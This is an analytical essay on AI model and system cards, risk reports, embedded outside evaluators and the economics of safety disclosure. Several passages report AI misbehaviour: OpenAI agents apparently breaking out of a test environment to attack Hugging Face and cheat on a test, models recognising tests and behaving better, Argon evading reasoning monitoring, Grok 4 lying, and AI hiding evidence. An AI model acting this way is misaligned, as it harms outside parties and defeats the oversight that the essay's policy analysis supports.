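| Company | Emphasis in late 2025 | Risks | Safeguards |
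|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Risks from agents, alignment, cheating on tasks, the model's own welfare | 60% | 80% |
| OpenAI | Outside red teams, biological and cyber tests, deception | 60% | 80% |
| Google | Training data, architecture, safety tests, severe risks | 20% | 40% |
| Meta | Environmental footprint, safeguards, fine-tuning | 20% | 0% |
| xAI | Refusals, resistance to attack, dual-use risks | 0% | 0% |

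Anthropic and OpenAI were clearly ahead on safety evidence, but their cards still differ a good deal. After reading Anthropic's cards for Claude Mythos and Claude Opus 4.7, Mowshowitz found the GPT-5.5 card thin, and he was not confident that its tests would reveal a new alignment problem or dangerous capability. He thought the model was probably safe enough, but he based that partly on people's reactions to it.

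Google has since changed its reporting the most. Its Argon report adds assessments of how far AI has automated the company's own research, the risk of losing control of its models, and the models' tendency to misbehave. Google said it had expanded its reporting because capabilities were advancing quickly.

xAI and Meta also publish more than they did. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, describe Grok 4.6, from August 2026, as the first Grok model with extensive documentation. xAI had published something earlier, since Mamirov and colleagues reviewed its material on Grok 4.1. Meta has three cards from August and September 2026 in the same project's index, Free Systems' *Model Cards*, including separate ones for Muse Spark 1.2 and 1.3.

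### Why length is a poor measure

Free Systems, the newsletter behind that project, collected 22 model and system cards and supporting material, totaling about 476,000 words. Reading them all at 250 words a minute would take almost 32 hours. Anthropic's cards were the longest on average. OpenAI's longest, for GPT-6 Astra, was about 28,000 words.

Even the length of a company's documentation depends on which documents are counted. Google's safety report on Argon is more than 15 times as long as its model card. Adding the report to a comparison of documents called "model card" or "system card" would move Google from among the briefest developers to among the most thorough. Page counts also leave out whatever a card leaves to earlier documents.

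More pages don't necessarily make the results clearer, either. Mowshowitz was glad to have the Argon report but found it frustrating to read, because it often focused on the wrong details and gave scores he couldn't interpret. A sentence or two would fix many of the omissions that Reed and colleagues found, such as not reporting how human experts scored on the same test.

### Results that readers cannot compare

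Campsie and colleagues tried to fit the most useful facts about each model onto something the size of a Pokémon card. They found that companies often run different tests, and that even when two companies report the same test, they may use different questions, scaffolds or levels of reasoning effort. On many older tests, the best models now score so close to the maximum that small differences mean little.

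OpenAI's system card for Astra lists an ARC-AGI-3 score of 99.9, which Astra achieved with OpenAI's own memory features. A reader who compared that figure with a rival's score from the standard harness would greatly overestimate Astra's lead.

Comparisons within one company can be just as difficult, especially for modes that use more computation. OpenAI reported several dangerous-capability results for GPT-5.4 Thinking, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Pro, but not for GPT-5.4-Pro. GPT-5.5-Pro often did much better than the other two. Suppose, with invented figures, that it scores 70% on a test. If GPT-5.4-Pro would have scored 68%, the most powerful product on sale has barely changed, but if it would have scored 50%, customers have gained a much more dangerous tool. Readers can't tell from the published results which is true.

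Mowshowitz noticed a different problem in Google's Argon report. It sometimes compared Argon with Gemini 3.8 Flash and sometimes with Gemini 3.1 Pro, always in a way that made Argon look better. He saw this most clearly in the results on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Each comparison may be accurate, but readers can't tell from them whether Argon is worse than either older model on some measure. Comparing Argon with both models every time would solve this.

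Better formats could remove some of these obstacles. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a single format for scattered test results, which would make it easier to see which scores are comparable. By design, the format doesn't cover whether a score is good enough for safety, because that depends on how people use the model and on local rules.

That judgement is hard even for the developer. OpenAI gave a single bias score of 0.0112 in the GPT-5.5 card, and Mowshowitz could not tell whether that was good or what it meant in practice. Google DeepMind acknowledged in its safety report on Gemini 3 Pro that its estimates of harm from severe dangers are "highly uncertain" because there is so little historical data. It uses them mainly to decide which scenarios to examine first.

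## What are the objections to system cards, and do they hold?

Most objections to system cards are partly valid, but they are usually reasons to add something, such as outside review, rather than to stop publishing. The hardest objection to answer is that models can increasingly detect when they are being tested, because this also weakens the alternatives to system cards.

### Companies mark their own work

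The developer that writes a system card also designs the tests, runs them and interprets the results, and it usually wants to release the model. Barrett and colleagues warn that confirmation bias and conflicting incentives can weaken a developer's argument about its own model. This can happen even when staff are honest, because people tend to stop looking for problems once results match what they expected.

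Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, for example, argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research, and cited a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR (2026) reviewed that argument in May and found that the survey was too small, its questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

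So Anthropic was probably right, but for reasons that its report did not establish. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A company that assesses itself is unlikely to publish that kind of dissent.

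Reviewers' access limits how good an outside review can be. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write that outside evaluators often get limited access to models, limited information and little time. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review, although it removed nothing.

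In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let "embedded evaluators" work inside their companies. By mid-October, six METR employees had Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. The METR employees cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can demand narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings. METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing the redacted material.

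Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thinks six people cannot audit a leading AI company. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he points out that large banks have teams of resident examiners, and predicts that METR's team will spend most of its time keeping up with the documents. He is probably right that they will miss things, but small teams have already found problems that the companies missed. According to METR's *Updates*, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. A METR employee and a Redwood Research employee later did the same at OpenAI, with similar results.

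A bigger weakness is that the companies choose their evaluators. Anthropic's first named embedded evaluator was the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, and the two already run a joint business group (Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*). A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, a standard Accenture would not meet.

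Illinois will at least require annual audits from 2028. But the developer still hires the auditor, who only checks compliance. A developer whose framework ignores runtime upgrades could release a much stronger mode without new tests and still pass. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits of the safety practices themselves, which could also examine whether the framework is good enough.

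Outside reviews can also come late. METR's review of Anthropic's section on automated research appeared almost four months after the cut-off date for the models it covered, and Anthropic had released newer models by then. For a runtime upgrade, an evaluator who tests the new mode before release is therefore more useful than one who reviews the documents afterwards. METR already tests some models before release, including Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026.

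### Release day may be too late

In a January 2025 post, "AI models can be dangerous before public deployment", METR argued that testing before release is not an adequate way to manage AI risk. A company's staff may use a model for weeks before customers do, often with fewer restrictions, and the company may never release it.

The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 shows a limit of publishing system cards only at release. OpenAI's agents broke out of an isolated internal test environment and attacked Hugging Face, apparently to cheat on the test. Fortune (2026) reported that two models were involved: GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released, and a more capable, unreleased research system. Even a thorough card for Sol could not have covered the other model, and a release-day card for that model would have come after the attack.

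OpenAI has since begun to cover internal deployment in its system cards. Its card for GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol has a section on it, according to the table of contents in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026). But the company still publishes this information only when it releases the model.

Periodic risk reports are a better answer because they do not depend on a release. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's reports cover every model it has deployed publicly by a "coverage date" no more than 30 days before publication. They also cover models used only by its staff if those models pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those in earlier reports. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August included an unreleased "Model 2", which was slightly more capable overall than Claude Mythos 5. Model 2 had no system card, so the public would not have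 learned of its risks from one.

Even so, a rule like Anthropic's might not have caught the danger at OpenAI. The rule gives the company 30 days after it decides that an internal model is significantly riskier, and a model still in testing may not count as deployed.

Risk reports can also cover a runtime upgrade months late, or not at all. Suppose a report has a coverage date of 15 July and the company launches a stronger mode on 16 July. The company can publish the report in mid-August without mentioning the mode. If it then waits the full six months, the next report will appear in mid-February, seven months after customers got access. If the company withdraws the mode before the next coverage date, neither report has to cover it.

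The information could come out sooner in two ways. First, Anthropic promises a separate analysis for a significantly more capable model, which would apply if a new mode counts as one. It published such an analysis for Claude Mythos Preview, the *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), in April 2026, on the same day as that model's system card. Second, Anthropic promises to keep its safeguards in line with its last report or to track and report noteworthy changes, so it should report an upgrade that relaxes a safeguard, usually in the next risk report. An upgrade that only adds computation would not trigger the second promise.

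Even the next report might not show what the mode added, because Anthropic says it will probably analyse similar models together. A single assessment of a model and its high-compute mode could be correct without showing whether the mode is more dangerous.

These reports also depend heavily on trust. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes flexibility as the policy's fundamental design principle. Anthropic can change the policy at any time, as long as it publishes the new version by the day it takes effect.

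Outsiders can also assess internal models directly. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of misalignment risks from the AI agents they used internally. METR's assessment period began four days after Google released the upgraded Deep Think. But the study concerned internal agents, so it could not replace a document about a mode that Google was selling to the public.

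Risk reports and outside assessments therefore cover unreleased models much better than system cards do. For an upgrade that goes straight to customers, release day is still the right deadline for a system card.

### New models arrive too quickly for full cards

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 two months after Opus 4.5. Its system card for Claude Mythos Preview is 244 pages long. A company that wrote a card of that length every two months would produce almost 1,500 pages a year, and much of this would describe safeguards that had not changed.

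The Mythos documents also show signs of haste. A day after publishing the card, Anthropic removed a quotation from Opus 4.6 that it had attributed to Mythos, and corrected its account of another organisation's findings. These errors were fairly minor. Three days after publishing its risk update on the same model, Anthropic made a more important correction, clarifying that the people who had tried to defeat its monitoring had attacked only one key component, not the whole system. Readers of the first version could have thought the monitoring had passed a much harder test.

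A short update would take less writing and leave more time for checking. It can still be fairly thorough. OpenAI's October 2026 update for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, for example, has more than 20 sections, on subjects such as jailbreaks, hallucinations, mental health and whether the models obey restrictions.

After a runtime upgrade, the developer should choose tests according to what changed. If it increases the inference budget, it should mainly run new hacking and research tests, because extra computation is most likely to help there. If it gives the model access to the web, it should repeat the prompt-injection tests, and if it lets the model edit files, it should check for accidental deletion. It has much less reason to repeat its tests for hateful content after any of these changes if the weights and filters are the same.

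The more serious problem is that testing is falling behind, and short updates can't solve it. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic's models were improving much faster than its formal testing procedures. Opus 4.6 did so well on the company's cybersecurity tests that the tests could no longer measure improvement. Anthropic also could not use its usual method to rule out a higher level of danger from automated research, so it relied on a survey of its employees. Mowshowitz thought the release was justified but that the system for deciding on releases had broken down.

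A company in that position needs better tests or more time. If it publishes a shorter card, it should say which questions it could not answer. Otherwise readers may assume that whatever the card omits has not changed.

### Details could help attackers or competitors

Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of the information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. These reasons deserve different weight, since keeping a working attack method secret protects the public, while keeping the details of a model's training secret mainly protects the company. But the two kinds of information are hard to separate in practice. According to NDTV, a person familiar with the negotiations over outside evaluators told Reuters that information the companies regard as crucial intellectual property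 can also matter for assessing risk.

Trade secrecy can leave even a long document vague. Mowshowitz found that, for this reason, Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon gave little detail about the model's safeguards. He could tell that Google used several kinds of automated filters and monitors, but he learned little about how they worked.

A developer that upgrades a model at run time can keep a dangerous scaffold private and still publish its token budget and scores, which would be of little use to an attacker. Rivals might learn something about the developer's costs from the budget, but that is a weak reason to withhold it, particularly if customers already pay by the token.

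Redaction works best when readers know that something is missing and somebody independent has seen what was removed. Anthropic promises to disclose each redaction in its risk reports and aims to explain it briefly. At least 200 employees receive the full report, so staff can object if the public version is misleading. In a full outside review, the reviewers also judge whether the redactions are reasonable and whether any are relevant to their disagreements with the company.

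However, Anthropic must get an outside review only if its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, asks for one, or if a report is significantly redacted and covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. For heavily redacted reports on less capable models, it otherwise promises only to work towards regular review.

A confidential report to a regulator, such as the EU's Model Report, is the best place to describe a dangerous scaffold or an unfixed weakness in a safeguard. But it does little to help a business choose a model or a researcher check a claim. If the regulator finds the tests inadequate and says nothing publicly, customers cannot tell a well-tested mode from a badly tested one. The risk of helping attackers therefore justifies moving some pages into a confidential report, but it is a poor reason to release a new mode without any public document.

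### Cards can reassure falsely or serve as marketing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release to the general public because, it said, the model was too good at finding unknown security flaws. It offered Mythos only to selected companies, which could use it to fix their software. Calling a product too dangerous to sell also makes it sound impressive, and some people were sceptical. Newport raised this doubt in the title of *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?* Ars Technica's *AI on the couch* (2026) called the card a "fascinating document" but did not judge whether the security claim was true.

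In *Claude Mythos*, Mowshowitz admitted that he was taking Anthropic's word for the danger, but he had reasons to trust it. Anthropic had publicly identified many bugs and gained the cooperation of some of the world's largest technology and security companies, so a false claim would have quickly backfired. The model's success in AISI's simulated network attack that month also supported the general claim of danger, although AISI did not test Anthropic's claims about flaws in real software.

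Other critics thought the card was too reassuring. Anthropic called Mythos its best-aligned model to date. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, compared this to an examination in imperial China, where the cleverest candidate would probably write the best essays on Confucian ethics. High marks would show that he could predict what the examiners wanted, not that he was ethical. Yudkowsky suggested that Anthropic could truthfully claim only "new high scores on our alignment benchmarks".

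Nate Soares of MIRI argued that Anthropic had found warning signs in the model's behaviour and trained them away without understanding their cause. Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic and drafted some of the card's language, replied that the card had been fairly clear that the company's current methods would not be good enough for superintelligent AI. He had wanted to be blunter and said that with more time he would have pushed for different wording. Soares welcomed the frank passages but objected to the repeated praise for the model's alignment.

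Mowshowitz's view was closer to Soares's, though he thought Soares was asking too much. He believed that so many different tests would catch most serious problems, but that a misaligned model could still pass them all using relatively simple strategies. He wrote that a test with a "model organism", a model that researchers deliberately train to have a hidden flaw, confirmed this. He was still confident that Anthropic was right about Mythos itself.

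These criticisms are strong objections to broad verdicts such as "best-aligned", but much weaker objections to the measurements in the card. If Anthropic had used Yudkowsky's wording, readers could have learned what it observed without having to accept its inferences.

The cards are also hard to dismiss as pure marketing, since some of them contain so much bad news. Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* describes the GPT-6 Astra card as "screaming that things are horribly wrong" to anyone willing to listen. David Robinson, the card's lead writer, later resigned from OpenAI and wrote that AI companies were not being nearly careful enough. His case suggests that a company can report its problems candidly and still not do enough about them.

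A safety case could make false reassurance harder because the developer has to show how its evidence supports its verdict, but the one Barrett and colleagues reviewed did not fully do this. They recommended that reviewers find out how long a safety case remains valid, and that Google DeepMind explain what behaviour would invalidate its case. They thought this particularly important because the company was actively trying to improve some of the abilities whose absence made the model safe.

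For runtime upgrades, the developer would also need to state the largest inference budget, the scaffolds and the tools that its safety argument covers. Outsiders can check a new product against a claim such as "safe with up to 10 million tokens per task and no web access". If the card only calls the model "safe", readers may still be reassured by it after the company starts selling a mode with ten times the budget.

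### Models can recognise tests

If a model detects that it is in a test, it may behave better than it would in real use. Google's results for Gemini 4 Argon showed a much higher rate of this "evaluation awareness" than before, according to Mowshowitz, who found it unclear how much it had affected the other results. In reasoning that he quotes, Argon rejected hijacking a compiler, a program that turns code into working software, because "I will become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper". The model behaved well, but its reason might not apply when it thinks nobody is studying it.

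A simple formula shows how this distorts results. Suppose a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test and normally whenever it does not. If it misbehaves in a share *q* of real tasks and recognises a share *a* of tests, the rate of misbehaviour in testing will be:

Measured rate = *q* × (1 − *a*)

A hypothetical model that misbehaves in 4% of real tasks, but recognises 75% of tests and behaves well in those, would have a measured misbehaviour rate of 1%. If its successor misbehaved just as often in real use but recognised 90% of tests, its measured rate would be 0.4%. The developer could truthfully report a 60% fall in measured misbehaviour even though customers would see no improvement.

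The developer could correct for this if it knew how many tests the model recognised, but it can only estimate the number because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. If the measured rate is 1% and the model recognises between 50% and 90% of tests, the real rate could be anywhere from 2% to 10%.

Evaluation awareness does less damage to tests of ability. A model that breaks into a test network has shown it can, whether or not it knew it was being tested. A failure is less informative, because the model could have failed on purpose. But Mowshowitz thinks it would be very difficult for today's models to hide a severe problem this way, since testers can compare results across many tests and with earlier models.

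Reading the model's reasoning is a partial remedy, and Google considers it one of its most effective ways to monitor its models. Argon's reasoning is readable by default. Argon can often evade this monitoring when it has a reason to, but doing so makes it worse at hard tasks. This is mildly encouraging for modes that use more computation on hard problems, because a model that needs its written reasoning to succeed is less able to hide its intentions. But longer reasoning may also give the model more opportunity to detect that it is being tested, so developers should measure evaluation awareness with the new mode switched on.

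Evidence from real use is better still, because there is no test to recognise. A developer can't have much of this evidence on release day, but could publish an update a month or two later comparing how often the model misbehaved in tests and in customers' work. If it misbehaved much more often in customers' work, readers would know to discount the original results. But monitoring has limits too. METR warned in October 2026 that AI systems could start covering up evidence of their misbehaviour.

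Replacing system cards with another kind of document would not avoid this problem. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, may be more common than the company believes. Outside auditors would have the same problem if they relied on the same tests.

### What each alternative would reveal

Suppose a developer gives an existing model ten times its usual inference budget and sells the result as a new mode, one day after the coverage date of its latest risk report. The table shows what the public could learn from each kind of document. The timing for risk reports follows Anthropic's policy, and the timing for confidential reports follows the EU's Code of Practice.

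| Document | What it would reveal about the new mode | When |
|---|---|---|
| System card | Test results, remaining risks and safeguards with the mode switched on, but the budget only if the developer states it | Release day, if the developer is on time |
| Short update | The new budget, the results of any repeated tests, and why the older results still apply | Release day, with evidence from real use later |
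| Risk report | The mode's effect on overall risk, if the developer analyses it separately | Up to seven months later, unless the developer decides that the mode needs its own analysis |
| Safety case | Whether the mode goes beyond what the original argument covered, if that argument states a maximum budget | As soon as the developer announces the new budget |
| Outside audit | Whether the developer followed its own rules and, with deeper access, whether its tests were good enough | Often months later, or by release day if the evaluators test the mode in advance |
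| Confidential report | Possibly nothing, although the regulator would see the full results if the mode required a new assessment | Within 15 business days for the regulator, with no deadline for a public summary |

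## Are companies that disclose more criticised more than those that stay silent?

Companies that publish nothing about a model's safety are criticised, often harshly. But companies that publish give their critics specific facts to use against them, and sometimes the basis for a legal claim. In a February 2026 post about Deep Think, which Mowshowitz quotes, Nathan Calvin worried that incentives go wrong if companies that do nothing get a "free pass" while companies that disclose risks get scrutiny. He called that scrutiny "appropriate" and wanted more pressure on silent companies.

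Calvin's argument depends on whether silent companies escape criticism, and on whether other companies then disclose less. Economists have studied the second question for decades, and their first answer was optimistic.

### Why silence should look like bad news

In 1981, the economists Grossman and Milgrom each published a version of the argument that if companies can't lie and publishing costs little, almost all of them will disclose how good their products are, even if no law requires it. This is now called the unravelling argument.

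Suppose four AI companies have models with risk scores of 10, 20, 50 and 60, where lower is safer. The public knows the four scores but not which company has which. Each company can publish its true score or say nothing, and each wants to look as safe as possible.

If all four stay silent, people will assume that each company has the average score, 35. Company A, with a score of 10, does better by publishing. The average of the other three is about 43, so company B publishes its 20. The average of the last two is 55, and company C publishes its 50 to avoid being mistaken for D. D then gains nothing by staying silent, because everyone can work out that its score is 60.

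Calvin would not need to worry in this world, because a company that released a powerful model without a system card would look as bad as the worst company that might plausibly be hiding something. It would therefore have a strong reason to publish.

### When the argument fails

The unravelling argument needs several conditions, and AI companies meet few of them well.

People must be able to trust what a company publishes. If Company D could choose easy tests and report a 10, Company A's honest 10 would prove nothing, and Company A would have less reason to publish it. Outsiders can check some claims in a system card, but they usually can't repeat the tests for dangerous capabilities.

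Companies must also have little to lose by publishing. Duke University's *Disclosure models* (2025), a set of teaching slides, explains that if disclosure is costly, silence no longer has to mean the worst news, because a company with middling news may decide that publishing isn't worth it. For an AI company, the criticism that follows has the same effect. Suppose that criticism makes any company that publishes look 20 points riskier than it is. A and B still publish, and appear to score 30 and 40. But C would appear to score 70, which is worse than the true score of the most dangerous company, so it stays silent, as D does. The public rates both C and D at 55.

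According to the same slides, the audience must also know that the company has something to disclose. This condition matters a great deal for runtime upgrades. Outsiders can reasonably assume that a company has run safety tests on a major new model. But when it adds parallel attempts to an old model, it may have run none because it thought the old results still applied. Outsiders can't tell that company from one that ran the tests and disliked the results. A company that fears a bad result can also protect itself by not running the test.

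Bond and Zeng's *Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes a different problem, which is that a company may not know what its audience wants. Their example is a firm selling securities to investors, some of whom like risky cash flows and some of whom don't. Disclosure is a gamble for a firm with very high or very low risk, since one kind of investor will pay much more than the other. If firms dislike gambles, these firms stay silent and only those with middling risk disclose.

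AI companies have a similarly divided audience. A high score on a hacking test may attract customers who want to find flaws in software, but it may also alarm regulators. By Bond and Zeng's reasoning, the companies with the most striking results could have the most reason to withhold them, even though the public needs those results most.

*False Modesty*, a paper in the same field, argues that announcing good news can make a company look mediocre, because the worst of the companies with good news has the most to gain from announcing it. This probably matters less for system cards, since the leading companies publish them routinely and readers infer little from the fact that a card exists.

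### An experiment on how people read silence

The argument also requires people to be suspicious enough. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested this in laboratories at New York University and Harvard Business School, and described the experiment in an article for VoxEU.

The researchers paired a "sender", who played the company, with a "receiver", who played the customer. The sender saw a secret number that stood for the quality of its product. It could show the receiver the number or say nothing, but it could not lie. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when receivers guessed high. Receivers knew how likely each number was and that the sender had seen the actual one.

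The rules removed most of the problems above. Disclosure was free, senders could not lie, and everyone knew that the sender had information and what the sender wanted. If the players had reasoned perfectly, senders would have shown every number except perhaps the lowest, and receivers would have assumed that a silent sender had the lowest number.

Senders showed good numbers and hid bad ones, and receivers guessed too high when they saw nothing. For example, suppose the numbers run from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and senders hide every 1 and 2. The hidden numbers then average 1.5. If receivers guess 2.5, a sender with a 1 benefits from staying silent, because receivers overestimate that sender's number by 1.5.

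Jin and colleagues found two reasons for the receivers' mistakes. Some receivers failed to anticipate which numbers senders would hide, and some had trouble working out what silence implied. In the published version of the study, *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) report that senders' beliefs about how receivers would act were accurate on average, and that senders who expected more trusting receivers hid more.

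In the laboratory, receivers did better when they learned the true number after each round. This is the most worrying finding for anyone who relies on public opinion to discipline AI companies, because the public rarely gets such feedback. A customer who trusts a silent company usually doesn't find out how dangerous its model was. But watchdogs and journalists point out when an AI company's document is missing, and the receivers had no such help.

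The table uses the same four invented companies and accounts for both the audience's trust and the harm criticism does. A sceptical audience works out what a company's silence implies, while a trusting one gives every silent company the overall average of 35.

| Company | True risk | Sceptical audience, no cost | Trusting audience, no cost | Sceptical audience, 20-point cost | Trusting audience, 20-point cost |
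|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | Publishes | Publishes | Publishes | Publishes |
| B | 20 | Publishes | Publishes | Publishes | Silent |
| C | 50 | Publishes | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| D | 60 | Exposed either way | Silent | Silent | Silent |

In the last column, only the safest company, A, publishes, which is close to what Calvin fears. If silent companies got a literal free pass, with people treating them as having no risk at all, even A would stop publishing.

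### Five missing or late cards

Since early 2025, companies have released at least five prominent models or products without a system card. All five drew public criticism.

| Release | Available from | Card published | Delay | The company's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's deep research | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 | 23 days | It had tested before launch |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | Late March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | About three weeks | It had tested before launch and a report was coming |
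| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | None at launch | No card planned | It was not a frontier model |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | By 20 August 2025 | Between 8 days and six weeks | No reply to Fortune's questions |
| Google's Deep Think upgrade | 12 February 2026 | Later that month | At most 16 days | Its framework required nothing, but it had run extra tests |

Deep research is an agent that searches the web and writes reports. OpenAI released it on 2 February 2025, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Unveils AI Research Tool After DeepSeek Disruption*, and it ran on a version of o3, a model OpenAI had not yet released. Google did the same a year later, when it first offered Gemini 3.1 Pro to customers inside Deep Think. OpenAI released deep research without a system card, and in *We’re in Deep Research*, Mowshowitz called this strongly against the spirit of OpenAI's promises to governments.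 The policy researcher Miles Brundage was excited to try the product but sad that OpenAI had not even briefly discussed its attempts to break it.

OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) reports that the company did rigorous safety testing before releasing the product to Pro subscribers. The card's introduction on OpenAI's website adds that the company did more testing before widening access. The card came out after Pro users got access but before the wider release, which is better than publishing it after everyone has access.

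Google's delay in publishing a safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro had longer-lasting consequences. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, that nobody would bring a car or a plane to market first and look into its safety later. Google released its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) a week after that article, and critics then complained about the card. Fortune reported that at least one governance expert found the six-page document meagre and worrying. Google called any suggestion that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate".

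Any reprieve Google gained by staying silent was short, and the criticism continued after it published the card. Nolan (2025) reports in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* that 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter in late August accusing Google DeepMind of violating its safety commitments. The card had been public for more than four months by then.

Google also said it would publish a fuller safety report "once per model family". Fortune reported that Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology worried that Google might not publish separate results for versions it had trained further for purposes such as coding or cybersecurity. Such versions can behave very differently from the original. A stronger runtime mode raises the same worry, since its family already has a report.

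OpenAI, by contrast, did not claim that a system card for GPT-4.1 was on the way. A spokesperson said the model was "not a frontier model", according to a TechCrunch report carried by AllSides (2025). Researchers accused OpenAI of lowering its standards. OpenAI answered that GPT-4.1 added no new kinds of input or ways of interacting, even though it was faster and better than GPT-4o (*OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT*). By the time OpenAI brought the model to ChatGPT, it had launched a web page for safety results and promised to publish them more often, TechCrunch reported.

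This was a reasonable argument for publishing a shorter document, but a weak argument for publishing nothing. OpenAI must have had grounds for thinking that GPT-4.1 was no more dangerous than its best models, and it could have explained them in a page. Like Google with Deep Think, OpenAI said that the release was not the kind that needed a card, which left outsiders unable to tell whether there was anything to disclose.

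### What xAI's silence concealed

Grok 4 is a rare case where a company's silence can be compared with what it later published. The programmer Simon Willison noticed within a day of the release that the model had no card (Willison, 2025). Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the omission "reckless", and Boaz Barak of OpenAI objected that xAI had released the model "without any documentation of their safety testing" (Storyboard18's *OpenAI and Anthropic warn*). Both work for competitors, as Barak acknowledged, so they had an interest in making xAI look bad, but they were right that the document was missing.

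Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, replied that the company had tested for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. Marks wondered which tests xAI had run, whether it had run them properly and whether the results called for more safeguards (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*).

xAI gave some answers in its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), last updated on 20 August. With safeguards removed, the consumer version of Grok 4 scored 71% and the developer version 60% on the text questions of the Virology Capabilities Test, where human experts score 22.1%. On a test of finding errors in biological laboratory procedures, they scored 44% and 47%, compared with 38.4% for experts. xAI named biology as its area of highest concern and described filters that block help with biological and chemical weapons.

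xAI had therefore left something important undisclosed in July, although it judged the overall risk of misuse and loss of control to be low. It would have been wrong at that time to assume that Grok 4 was an ordinary chatbot, and probably also wrong to assume that it was as dangerous as a model could be.

The card also gave critics new material. Grok 4 lied in 43% of cases on a test that pressures models to contradict their own beliefs, and xAI's framework accepted any rate below 50%. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* called thresholds like this one near-meaningless. Nobody could have made that criticism in such detail before xAI published its results.

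xAI has gone on publishing. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), dated 7 April, covers malicious use, loss of control and dangerous capabilities, and it describes single-agent and multi-agent modes of the same model. Public criticism may have contributed to the change, but California's disclosure law had also come into force in the meantime.

### When disclosure supplies the criticism

OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex is the clearest case of a company suffering for what it published. OpenAI released this coding model on 5 February 2026 and said it was the first to reach the "High" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. The same day, Fortune reported OpenAI's own warning in *OpenAI's new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities* (Goldman, 2026), whose headline went on to say that the model "raises unprecedented cybersecurity risks".

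Five days later, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made a more serious charge. It alleged that OpenAI had broken California's SB 53 by failing to follow its own framework. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, the framework calls for safeguards, once cyber risk is high, to stop a misaligned model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project said that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before release.

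OpenAI replied that the safeguards were needed only if high cyber risk was combined with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the model's system card. GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in indirect tests, and the company's internal experts agreed. But OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive way to measure this autonomy.

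The Midas Project used that uncertainty against OpenAI. It argued that the company couldn't show that the new model lacked the ability to complete tasks autonomously, because its previous, less advanced model already led global benchmarks for this. It also said OpenAI should have fixed an unclear rule before the release, not in a document released with the model. Calvin also thought the rule looked clear. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

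The Midas Project has the stronger argument about timing. A framework doesn't really bind a company that can reinterpret it in the system card for the model it wants to release. It is harder to say whether OpenAI broke the law, because that depends on what the original wording required and how much weight a court would give OpenAI's reading.

But the dispute supports part of Calvin's argument. OpenAI's critics could compare the card with the framework because OpenAI had published both. Two days after Fortune reported the allegation, Google released the Deep Think upgrade without a card, so critics could not check Google's tests against its framework in the same way and could only ask where the tests were. At least one prominent critic, Calvin, criticised both companies.

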